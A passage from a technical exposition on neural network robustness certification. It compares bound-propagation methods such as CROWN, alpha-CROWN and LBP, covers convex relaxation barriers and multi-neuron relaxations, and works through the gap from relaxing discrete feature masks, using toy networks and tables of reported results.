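With the best slopes, the linear bounds equal the LP bounds for the same pre-activation limits. CROWN's slope gap is therefore 0.5 on the lower side of A, 0 on the upper side of A, and 0.375 on each side of B. The remaining slack of 0.125 on each side of B does not come from the choice of slopes.

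Fast-Lin gives tighter bounds than CROWN on both networks, although CROWN's lines enclose less area. For ReLU(s − 0.5), the area is 0.5 under CROWN's adaptive rule and 0.75 under Fast-Lin, but the largest vertical distance between the lines is 0.5 under the adaptive rule and 0.375 under Fast-Lin. When the final bound is attained at a corner of the box, the vertical distance at the ends of the interval is what matters. Two toy networks are too few to show which rule is better in general. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the adaptive rule let CROWN certify perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

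The upper bound on A is exact even though both neurons are unstable. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) explains when this happens and gives a quick test, which is to run the real network on the input at which the linear bound is attained. The true extreme lies between the network's output and the bound, so the difference between them is an upper limit on the slack, and the bound is exact if they are equal. For the upper bound on A, that input is the mask (1, 1), where the network outputs 1.5, the same as the bound. For CROWN's lower bound on B, it is (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 and the bound is −0.5, so the slack is at most 0.5. On a mask box, the input can always be a corner and hence a real mask, so the test also limits the slack relative to the discrete range. Zhu and colleagues added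 penalties based on this idea to training, which raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

### Loose pre-activation bounds

Networks A and B have only one hidden layer, so their pre-activation limits are exact. In deeper networks, the limits for later layers are themselves computed bounds, and their slack raises the upper lines and can make stable neurons look unstable.

Full CROWN computes limits for every hidden neuron by treating it as if it were an output. It starts with the first layer, then runs a backward pass from each neuron of the second layer to get that layer's limits. It uses those limits to draw lines for the passes from the third layer, and so on. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. CROWN-IBP avoids this by taking all hidden limits from IBP and running a single backward pass from the output.

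Suppose a further neuron receives network A's output minus 1.6 and the new network returns ReLU(A − 1.6). Since A never exceeds 1.5, the true output is always 0. The three methods give different upper bounds:

- IBP puts A between 0 and 2, so the new pre-activation appears to lie between −1.6 and 0.4. Its upper bound on the output is 0.4.
- CROWN-IBP uses the same limits, and the upper line works out as 0.2A. Continuing the backward pass through A gives 0.2(0.5 + 0.5s), which is at most 0.3.
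- Full CROWN first bounds A by 1.5. The pre-activation is then at most −0.1, the neuron is always inactive, and the upper bound is 0.

CROWN-IBP's error of 0.3 comes entirely from the limits. Changing the slopes of the lower lines in its final pass would not reduce the error, because every coefficient in that upper bound is positive, so the pass never uses a lower line.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called linear bound propagation (LBP, here the name of one particular algorithm). LBP works forward through the network and stores a linear upper and a linear lower function of the input for each neuron. To bound a new neuron, it goes back only one layer and then inserts the functions it has stored, so the work grows in proportion to the number of layers. Its bounds can be looser than those from a full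 backward pass because it fixes its lines early. If a later layer subtracts two neurons that share an ancestor, a full backward pass first adds up the ancestor's coefficients and then uses one line for it, whereas LBP may already have used the upper line in one place and the lower line in the other. CROWN-LBP uses LBP to bound the hidden neurons and runs a full backward pass only from the output. On a small MNIST classifier, the average time per image on one GPU was 0.006 seconds for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP, 0.032 for CROWN-LBP and 0.25 for CROWN.

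### Optimising the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a tool can search for good ones without risking a false proof and can stop the search whenever it likes. This is the idea of α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed in *Fast and Complete*. Write L(x, α) and U(x, α) for the linear bounds that the backward pass produces with slopes α. The two searches are

lower bound: max over α of min over x of L(x, α),
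upper bound: min over α of max over x of U(x, α).

The inner problem has the closed-form solution given earlier, and the tool uses gradients to search for a solution to the outer one. In Luna, LeCates and Wu's implementation, the search starts with the slopes from CROWN's adaptive rule. Each round runs a complete CROWN analysis, computes how the output bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1. Their experiments use 20 rounds. Because the problem is not convex, the search may not find the best slopes.

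The upper bound needs its own search. Although α only affects lower lines, the upper bound uses a neuron's lower line wherever its coefficient is negative, as with the subtracted neuron in network B. The best slopes for the two bounds usually differ. In B, the lower bound depends only on α₁ and the upper bound only on α₂. In a deeper network, the same neuron's slope can affect both bounds, and a single shared value would then be a compromise between them.

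Luna also keeps separate slopes for each backward pass that computes hidden limits. The objective includes only the output bound, but that bound depends on the hidden limits, so gradients reach those slopes too. The optimiser can sometimes improve the output bound temporarily by loosening a hidden limit, which may make more neurons unstable later. Luna therefore stores the tightest limit found so far for each neuron and never uses a looser one.

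Such details affect how tight the bounds are. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, on 11 sets of benchmark problems from the 2025 neural network verification competition. Both tools ran the same number of rounds at the same learning rate on a GPU. On a set of networks that approximate controllers, the output interval had an average width of 43.44 for Luna and 48.35 for auto_LiRPA, so Luna's was about 10% narrower. On the other ten sets, the widths differed by less than 4%, and on one of them Luna's were very slightly wider.

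Xu and colleagues claim that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than linear programming (LP). They agree that when both use the same pre-activation limits, the best slopes can at most match the LP. Their claim compares α-CROWN, which improves the limits and the output bound together, with an LP whose limits stay fixed at values from a method that takes little compute.

Extending network B to return ReLU(B + 0.25) shows the difference. The true output range is [0.25, 1.25], so the new neuron is always active. IBP and CROWN both put B between −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron's input, z = B + 0.25, appears to range from −0.25 to 1.75, and the neuron appears unstable. A linear program with these limits finds that z is at most 1.375, but then applies the upper line 0.875(z + 0.25) and returns an upper bound of about 1.42. Optimising the slopes tightens the limits on z to 0.125 and 1.375. This proves that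 the neuron is active, so its ReLU needs no approximation and the upper bound is 1.375.

A linear program given the improved limits would also return 1.375, so the advantage comes from updating the limits. This requires at least two hidden layers, because with only one the limits are already exact. The program's fixed limits must also be looser than those the optimised slopes can reach. Even then, an improvement isn't guaranteed, because the search can stop at poor slopes.

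### Networks trained with IBP

CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but earlier researchers had found its bounds to be very loose on networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues trace this looseness to the adaptive rule. IBP is a form of CROWN with constant lines, ReLU(l) below and ReLU(u) above, so its lower line for an unstable neuron is 0. The adaptive lower line of slope 1 is tighter than IBP's for positive z but looser for negative z, where it falls to l. Network A's lower bound of −0.5 is a small example of this problem.

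Lyu and colleagues' remedy, the tight strategy, keeps the usual upper line but always uses a lower slope of 0. These lines are at least as tight as IBP's at every point on the interval. They prove that with this strategy CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP, and those two are at least as tight as IBP. They sometimes write "always tighter", but the bounds can be equal, as in network B.

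They tested the explanation on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with IBP for input changes of 8.8/255, and computed bounds for changes of 8/255. The margin in the table is the mean lower bound on the difference when the other classes' scores are subtracted from the correct class's score. The verified error is the share of images whose label the method cannot prove.

| Method | Margin, adaptive rule | Margin, slope 0 | Verified error, adaptive rule | Verified error, slope 0 |
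|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.1252 | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | −12.016 | 2.1520 | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | −245,860 | 2.1278 | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | −151,630 | 2.1521 | 99.99% | 69.98% |

The network and inputs are the same throughout, so the entire difference between −245,860 and 2.1278 comes from the bounding lines. The adaptive rule loosens CROWN-IBP's bounds far less than those of the other two methods, probably because CROWN-IBP takes its hidden-layer limits from IBP. In LBP, poor lines in one layer loosen the limits for the next, which makes that layer's lines worse too. Lyu and colleagues say the results come from 100 test images, but 100 images can't produce an error such as 70.10%, so they presumably measured the errors on a larger sample. They didn't run full CROWN on this network because it needed more than 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour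 per image on a CPU. The evidence for their account of CROWN is therefore the proof and the table's results for related methods that need less computation.

With slope 0, the linear methods barely improve on IBP here. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to dead neurons, which are inactive for every input in the box. Most neurons in the IBP-trained network are dead, and IBP's lines are already exact for them. To check this explanation, they replaced each ReLU in the trained network with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. As they raised the constant, the methods' bounds differed more, and at 0.01 LBP was much tighter than IBP. They also designed an activation function that becomes flat again above an adjustable point, so that a neuron can be insensitive to perturbations without always outputting 0. CIFAR-10 networks with this function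 had lower verified errors than ReLU networks in almost all settings.

In a normally trained network, by contrast, more than 95% of neurons were unstable, and the choice between constant and sloping lines matters a great deal. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave output intervals between 10 and 1,000 times narrower than IBP and CROWN-IBP over a broad range of perturbation sizes. The adaptive rule generally did better than slope 0 on such networks. Neither rule is always better, but both give sound bounds, so a tool can compute both and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

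### An error bound for parallel lines

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, derives a limit on how large the slack can be. For ReLU networks with Fast-Lin's parallel lines it is

slack on either side ≤ Σ |aᵢ| · uᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The sum runs over the unstable neurons in all layers. The fraction is the vertical distance between a neuron's two lines, and aᵢ is the coefficient on that neuron's output when the backward pass reaches it. A neuron contributes a lot only if its lines are far apart and the network's output depends strongly on it. In networks A and B, each distance is 0.375 and each coefficient is 1 or −1, so the limit is 0.75. Fast-Lin's actual slack is 0.25 below and 0 above on A, and 0.375 on each side on B.

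The proof assumes that the upper and lower lines of each neuron have the same slope. This makes the coefficients identical in the upper and lower passes, so the two bounds differ only by constants that are easy to add up. CROWN's adaptive rule and α-CROWN violate this assumption, so the formula does not apply to them.

Tang also examines how the slack changes with depth, using IBP limits and layers that all have the same width d. If no weight is negative and every bias is 0, every pre-activation after the first layer is non-negative, so all those neurons are stable and only the first layer adds slack. If every weight equals 1/dᵖ, the slack shrinks towards zero with depth when p is greater than 1, and it can grow without limit when p is less than 1. Tang calls this a phase transition, but the slack stays the same relative to the true output range. After the first layer, such a network multiplies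 its values by d¹⁻ᵖ at every layer, so the range and the slack grow or shrink by the same factor.

Carrying the backward pass all the way to the input can make a bound arbitrarily worse than stopping at a hidden layer. The effect is small in network A, where stopping at the two ReLU outputs and using their IBP intervals, [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], gives a lower bound of 0. Continuing to the input gives −0.25 with Fast-Lin's lines and −0.5 with CROWN's. Tang's algorithm, IBP-Lin, therefore computes both the interval bound and the linear bound for each pre-activation and keeps the tighter limit on each side. Combining IBP with CROWN in this way gives [0, 1.5] for network A, which is the exact range over the box. For network B it still gives [−0.5, 1.5], because both methods return that interval.

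## The convex relaxation of each neuron

Even with the best slopes, the bounds on network B's output have a slack of 0.125 on each side. This slack is the convex relaxation gap, which comes from replacing each unstable ReLU with a convex region.

### The triangle relaxation and the LP bound

Take an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and let h be its output. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation is the triangle with those three corners:

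h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A convex set that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so any convex set that contains the bent line must contain the whole triangle. The triangle is therefore the smallest convex relaxation that involves only z and h.

The LP bound comes from a linear program whose variables are the network's inputs and every neuron's z and h. Its constraints are the input box, the exact equation z = Wh′ + b for each layer, the three inequalities for each unstable neuron, and either h = z or h = 0 for each stable neuron. A solver maximises or minimises the output under these constraints. The linear program keeps both lower edges of the triangle, whereas CROWN must use a single lower line per neuron.

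For network B, write p for ReLU(s − 0.5) and q for ReLU(s − 1.5), so that the output is p − q. The triangles are

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ s − 0.5,  p ≤ 0.75s,
q ≥ 0,  q ≥ s − 1.5,  q ≤ 0.25s.

The program's largest value of p − q is 1.125, at s = 1.5, p = 1.125 and q = 0. No input produces this combination, because p is 1 when s is 1.5. The program gets p = 1.125 by averaging the neuron's outputs at s = 2 and s = 0, which are 1.5 and 0, with weights of three quarters and one quarter. The same average for the other neuron would give q = 0.375 and p − q = 0.75, which is inside the true range. But each triangle constrains only one neuron, so the program can average p and leave q at 0. The lower bound of −0.125 arises the same way at s = 0.5, where the program averages q up to 0.125 and leaves p at 0.

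In network A the LP bound is [0, 1.5], which is exactly the continuous range. Baader and colleagues prove a lemma that if two functions of one variable are both convex, adding their convex hulls on an interval gives the convex hull of their sum. Network A adds two convex functions of s, so relaxing them separately does not loosen the bound. Network B subtracts one, which makes that term concave, so the lemma does not apply.

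### Why better slopes cannot beat the linear program

A linear bound is a proof that consists of adding up inequalities. To bound network B from above with slope α for the second neuron's lower line, take p ≤ 0.75s, then α times q ≥ s − 1.5, then 1 − α times q ≥ 0. Together they give

p − q ≤ 0.75s − α(s − 1.5).

The slope α is therefore the weight on one lower edge of the triangle in the proof, and 1 − α is the weight on the other. For any α from 0 to 1, the inequality holds at every point the linear program allows, including a point the network cannot produce, where p − q is 1.125. So no slope can give an upper bound below 1.125, and the best slope, 0.75, gives exactly 1.125.

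In linear programming terms, the weights are the dual variables. Weak duality means that every valid set of weights gives a bound no tighter than the program's optimum, and strong duality means that some set of weights matches it. Salman and colleagues show that CROWN's backward pass quickly computes one valid set, since the coefficients it carries back through the layers are dual variables. Optimising the slopes improves the weights, but while the pre-activation limits stay fixed, the bound can get no tighter than the same linear program's optimum.

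### A barrier for a whole class of methods

Salman and colleagues use this observation to limit how tight the bounds from most of the fast methods that existed in 2019 can be. In their framework, a verifier replaces each nonlinear layer with a convex function below it and a concave function above it, and keeps the equations for the weights. IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all fit this framework, as does a method by Wong and Kolter that works with dual variables from the start. The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below the activation and the smallest concave function above it. For ReLU, these two functions form the triangle, so no method in the framework that uses the same pre-activation limits can give a tighter bound than the triangle's LP.

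Strong duality holds for the relaxed problem, meaning its optimum equals that of its dual, provided the input set is convex and the bounding functions have limited steepness (a finite Lipschitz constant) between each neuron's limits. Methods that work on this dual therefore cannot produce a tighter bound than the relaxed problem itself.

The second theorem concerns an idea from Dvijotham and colleagues, who took the dual of the original problem without relaxing any neuron first. This dual gives the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation, provided no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input, which is true of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows. The bounds match because the dual only minimises linear functions over each neuron's graph, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Taking the dual therefore has the same effect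 as replacing each neuron's graph with its convex hull.

### How large the gap is in practice

To measure the barrier, Salman and colleagues had to solve linear programs exactly for the hidden neurons as well as the output, because the triangles depend on the pre-activation limits. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take roughly 11 days at ten seconds per program. The experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years.

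One set of experiments measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that the network gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, because each successful attack is an actual error. Verifiers give an upper bound, because they treat every uncertified image as an error. The attack was PGD, the same search that PGD training uses. The exact method was mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) with a one-hour limit, and it gave a range when it ran out of time. "Greedy" is Wong and Kolter's fast method, and "full LP" uses linear programs throughout. All rows below use a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

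| Training | ε | PGD | MILP range | Full LP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
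| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks with ε = 0.1, MILP proves that the robust error is at most 34.37%, while the full LP can only prove a bound of 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the images, MILP proves the network robust but the full LP does not. Replacing the greedy method with the full LP lowered the bound by less than ten percentage points.

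The barrier is a serious problem for networks that were not trained to be easy to verify, but much less of one for those that were, such as networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. With ε = 0.3, the greedy method overestimates the error of such a network by 7 points and the full LP by only 0.32, so nearly all of the greedy method's excess comes from the bounding lines and the pre-activation limits. The full LP improves both, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes. That network is not much use, though, since it gets 39% of unaltered images wrong.

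The other set of experiments covered MNIST and CIFAR-10 and looked for the largest ε at which an image is still safe. A verifier gives a lower bound on this ε, and PGD gives an upper bound. On MNIST, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for those trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These are medians over only ten images per dataset, because solving the full LP takes so much computation. Networks with random weights gave similar results.

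A ratio of 5 means that the linear program is at most five times too pessimistic. PGD is an attack, so it shows only that the perturbation it found works. It may have missed a smaller one, so the true distance can be anywhere between the two values. A small gap would show that both values are nearly right, but a large gap can come from error in either value or both.

For robust error, the MILP results indicate that PGD misses some failures, but too few to explain most of the excess in the table. On the networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, where MILP always finished, PGD missed between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points of the true error. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained on attacks, PGD found errors on 11.51% of images and MILP on at least 14.36%. The ratios of 1.5 to 5 were reported without such a check, and exact answers are hardest to get for the larger networks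 in those experiments.

### Relaxing one neuron over all its inputs

The triangle treats a neuron's pre-activation as a single number and ignores which inputs produced it. The simplest case where this matters is the maximum of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU output to be as large as ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1). At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this is 0.5, which makes the upper bound on the network's output 1.5, although the true output is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and can't exceed 1.

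Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relax the whole neuron y = ReLU(w·x + b), with each input xᵢ in its own interval. Let aᵢ be the end of that interval where wᵢxᵢ is smallest and cᵢ the end where it is largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at aᵢ and the others at cᵢ. Whenever ℓ(I) is at least 0 but moving one more input k to its low end makes it negative, this inequality holds:

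y ≤ Σᵢ∈I wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ℓ(I)(xₖ − aₖ)/(cₖ − aₖ).

Their main theorem is that if the pre-activation can take both signs on the box, these inequalities (for sets I of inputs with non-zero weights), together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the box itself, describe the exact convex hull of the neuron. In the example, the new inequalities reduce to y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂, and the second gives the exact bound, x₂ + y ≤ 1. For some neurons with n inputs, the triangle's upper limit exceeds the new one at some points by an amount proportional to n.

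With d non-zero weights, the number of inequalities can be as high as ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient of d and ⌈d/2⌉, which is about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. A solver never has to list them all because, given a candidate solution, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, add it and solve again.

This relaxation does not tighten the output bounds for network B. Over the mask box, it replaces p ≤ 0.75s with p ≤ m₁ + 0.5m₂ and p ≤ 0.5m₁ + m₂. When m₁ = m₂ = 0.75, both inequalities still allow p to reach 1.125, and q can still be 0. The inequalities for q also leave the lower bound at −0.125.

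### Relaxing several neurons together

Network B needs a constraint that links its two neurons. As s goes from 0 to 2, the pair (p, q) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5). Every point on this path satisfies 0 ≤ p − q ≤ 1, so every point in the path's convex hull does too. A relaxation that includes this constraint gives output bounds of exactly 0 and 1.

Singh and colleagues introduced such a method in 2019 under the name k-ReLU. It jointly relaxes up to k unstable neurons from one layer as a function of their pre-activations. To be exact on network B, it must use the fact that the two pre-activations always differ by 1. With only their separate intervals, it would be no tighter than two separate triangle relaxations. Mao and colleagues point out that k-ReLU gives 1.5 on the maximum function for every k, because there is only one unstable neuron to relax.

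| Relaxation | max(x₁, x₂) | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | [0, 1.5] | [−0.125, 1.125] |
| One neuron over all its inputs | [0, 1] | [−0.125, 1.125] |
| Two neurons over their pre-activations | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The convex relaxation gap therefore has two separate parts even in tiny networks. Semidefinite programming, which Salman and colleagues also mention, can link neurons within a layer, but it is looser than the triangle relaxation on some networks, such as those with one neuron per layer.

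Tjandraatmadja and colleagues measured how much the tighter relaxations help on trained networks. They counted how many of the first 1,000 test images each method could verify, excluding misclassified ones. OptC2V adds their inequalities to the triangle's linear program in three rounds. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly pass, replaces each neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality and runs the pass again, all without a linear program. kPoly is Singh and colleagues' verifier based on k-ReLU, and its results come from their own paper. The last row counts the images on which a gradient attack failed, which is an upper bound on the number of robust images.

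| Method | 6 layers of 100, MNIST | 9 layers of 200, MNIST | Small convolutional, MNIST | Large convolutional, MNIST | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 652 | 359 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 307 | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 436 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

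On the six-layer network, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP. FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on every network except the large convolutional one. It was also much faster, taking 57 seconds per image on the nine-layer network, where the triangle LP took 47 minutes. A method that uses one well-chosen upper line per neuron can therefore verify more images than one that uses the triangle optimally. The gains were small on the large convolutional network, which was trained to be easy to verify and where the triangle LP already verified 743 images out of a possible 831. On the six-layer network, even the best method verified only about half of the images that survived the attack.

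*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that, in Singh and colleagues' work, relaxing three neurons at a time gave a region seven orders of magnitude smaller than DeepPoly's in one case and nine in another. If these figures refer to volumes, they can reflect much smaller differences in each dimension. For example, making every side of a ten-dimensional box five times shorter makes its volume about ten million times smaller.

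### Which functions the triangle can bound exactly

Rewriting network B as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(s − 0.5)) makes even IBP exact. Baader and colleagues ask when such a rewriting exists for continuous piecewise-linear functions. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds equal the true range on every input box.

For functions of one variable, IBP can be precise only when the function is monotone, whereas the triangle can also be precise for every convex function, such as network A's |s − 0.5|. Its precision also depends less on how the network computes the function. Suppose a network computes a convex function as a linear term plus a positive multiple of a ReLU at each bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, with the linear term adjusted to match, so the number of possible networks doubles with each bend. The triangle is precise for all of them. A relaxation with lower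 lines of slope 0 is precise for exactly one network of the corresponding form without a linear term.

Network A is that one network for |s − 0.5|. The network 0.5 − s + 2ReLU(s − 0.5) computes the same function, and the triangle also gives [0, 1.5] for it over the mask box, but lines of slope 0 give a lower bound of −1.5. That paper left open whether the triangle can be precise for functions of one variable that are neither convex nor monotone. A joint relaxation of a whole hidden layer can be precise for them, using a network with one hidden layer, because the output is then a linear function of the relaxed neurons.

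With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails on very simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) is precise under this relaxation. Their proof considers a neighbourhood of a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every ReLU in the network either never switches there or switches exactly on the line x₁ = x₂. In that neighbourhood, the network's bounds can be no tighter than those of the single-neuron formula above, which has a slack of 0.5 on a unit square. The maximum is convex and monotone, so the triangle relaxation cannot be precise for all functions with these two properties, even though finding the exact range of a monotone function on a box takes only two evaluations, one at each extreme corner.

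### Joint relaxations have a barrier too

Relaxing more neurons together does not remove the barrier in general. Mao and colleagues consider the strongest possible layer-by-layer method, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer, treating all its neurons jointly. They prove that for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the lower bound this method gives. A corresponding result holds for maxima and upper bounds.

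Network B's neurons are enough to show how this happens. Add a second hidden layer that computes

|p − 0.75| + |q − 0.25|,

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The pair (p, q) follows the bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the smallest output on that path is 0.25, at (0.75, 0). But the convex hull of the path also contains (0.75, 0.25), the midpoint between its two ends, where the output is 0. A layer-by-layer method passes the whole hull on to the next layer, so its lower bound is 0. Multiplying the output weights by 4T makes the error T. Scaling also stretches the true range, so this example alone doesn't show that the error can be large relative to the range, but Mao and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks as well.

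Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not prevent large errors either, unless the group covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction below 1, a method that takes the exact convex hull over that fraction of the layers at a time will still have an error larger than T on some network. The proof takes a network like the one above and inserts layers that output their input unchanged between its two halves, until no group of layers spans both. Taking all the layers at once is exact, but computing that hull means solving the original problem.

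Mao and colleagues also prove that for any ReLU network and any convex polytope of inputs, there is another network that agrees with it on that polytope and for which the strongest layer-by-layer method is exact. They present this as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, but the comparison is uneven because their theorem lets the network depend on the input set, while the impossibility theorem for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box. On the unit square alone, the triangle is also exact for the network 1 − ReLU(1 − max(x₁, x₂)). On the smaller box from 0 to 0.5, it gives this network an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The proof of Mao and colleagues' theorem uses a similar clipping step and needs the true minimum and maximum to build it, so it offers no way of finding them.

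The maximum function is a fair test that distinguishes the methods. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum of two inputs, and its bounds are exact on every box if the relaxation jointly covers its one unstable neuron and both inputs. Under the triangle relaxation, no network that computes this maximum can have exact bounds on every box. Mao and colleagues nest the formula to extend the result to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, and they need the joint relaxation for only one neuron per layer.

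## Replacing discrete masks by a continuous set

The mask relaxation gap remains even if a tool handles every neuron perfectly. In network A, for example, it is the slack of 0.5 below the discrete range. The gap's size depends on the network and on the continuous set that replaces the masks.

### The convex hull and the box around it

A method that needs a convex input set must include at least the convex hull of the masks, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A method that accepts only boxes must then widen the hull to the smallest box around it. Either step can loosen the bounds.

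If every mask is allowed, the convex hull of the masks is the whole box [0,1]ⁿ. For example, suppose feature 1 is kept with probability 0.3 and feature 2, independently, with probability 0.8. The mask is then (1, 1) with probability 0.24, (1, 0) with probability 0.06, (0, 1) with probability 0.56 and (0, 0) with probability 0.14. The average of the four masks with these weights is (0.3, 0.8), so this point is in the hull. The same construction works for every point of the box. When Boetius and colleagues replace the set of all masks by the box to bound Shapley values, they therefore go no further than the hull.

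A limit on how many features may change makes the hull smaller than the box. Suppose at most one of the two features may change, which leaves the masks (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the triangle where m₁ + m₂ is at most 1, but the smallest box around them is the whole square, including (1, 1).

| Input set | Values of s | Range of network A | Range of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks with at most one feature on | 0 and 1 | [0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
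| Their convex hull | 0 to 1 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| The box around the hull | 0 to 2 | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |

For network A, replacing the discrete masks with their hull lowers the minimum by 0.5, and then replacing the hull with the box raises the maximum by 1. For network B, the hull changes nothing, and the box raises the maximum by 0.5.

### When the hull costs nothing

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of masks. If v is affine, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the masks. An average cannot be larger than the largest value or smaller than the smallest, so v has the same minimum and maximum over the hull as over the masks.

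If v is convex, its value at a point in the hull is at most the weighted average of its values at the masks. The maximum over the hull therefore equals the maximum over the masks, but the minimum may be lower. Network A is convex, so its mask relaxation gap is 0 on the upper side, while the gap on the lower side is 0.5. If v is concave, the minimum over the hull equals the minimum over the masks.

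When every mask is allowed, v only needs to be affine in each entry of the mask separately, as m₁m₂ is, for its maximum and minimum over the box to equal those over the masks. Starting from any point in the box, we can move each entry in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering v, because an affine function of one variable reaches its maximum over an interval at an endpoint. After n moves the point is a mask whose value is at least as large as the starting value, and the same argument works for the minimum. The argument fails if the number of features that can be on is limited, because an entry may then be unable to move to 1 on its own. For example, with at most one feature on, m₁m₂ is 0 at every allowed mask but 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), which is in the convex hull of those masks.

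Moving one entry at a time also works for a function that never decreases in any entry. Network B is such a function, so it has no gap even though it is neither convex nor concave.

ReLU networks in general satisfy none of these conditions. Their output can switch between increasing and decreasing between two masks, as network A's does at s = 0.5. The mask relaxation gap can also grow with the number of features. For example, Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof uses the sum of the distances |mᵢ − ½| over n features. This sum is n/2 at every mask but 0 at the centre of the box, so the gap is n/2 on the lower side.

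Two functions can agree at every mask and still have different gaps. For any v, exactly one function agrees with v at every mask and is affine in each entry. Its value at a point m is the average of v over random masks that keep feature i with probability mᵢ. For network A, this function is 0.5 + m₁m₂. Its minimum over the box is 0.5, so it has no gap. Network A agrees with this function at all four masks but outputs 0 at (0.5, 0), where the function gives 0.5. Using this function in place of the network would remove the gap, but computing it directly requires evaluating the network at up to 2ⁿ masks.

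### Linear bounds take their extreme values at masks

A linear upper bound on v has the form a·m + d, and its largest value over the box is d plus the sum of the positive coefficients in a. The mask with mᵢ = 1 wherever aᵢ is positive, and 0 elsewhere, reaches this value, so the bound has the same maximum over the masks as over the box. Reversing the signs proves the same for the minimum of a linear lower bound.

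*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the general result that a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a closed and bounded set as over its convex hull. So once a tool has a linear bound, knowing that the inputs are discrete masks does not tighten the result. For example, CROWN's lower bound on network A, s − 0.5, has the same minimum, −0.5, over the four masks and over the box.

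The mask relaxation still loosens the bound on network A. Network A's smallest value over the masks is 0.5, but with the best slopes its lower bound is the constant 0, over both the masks and the box. The gap arises earlier, when the tool draws the lines. Those lines hold for every pre-activation between l and u, so the linear bound cannot exceed network A's output anywhere on the box, including at (0.5, 0), where that output is 0.

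Lines that only have to hold at the masks can do better. The masks give only s = 0, 1 and 2, and at these three values

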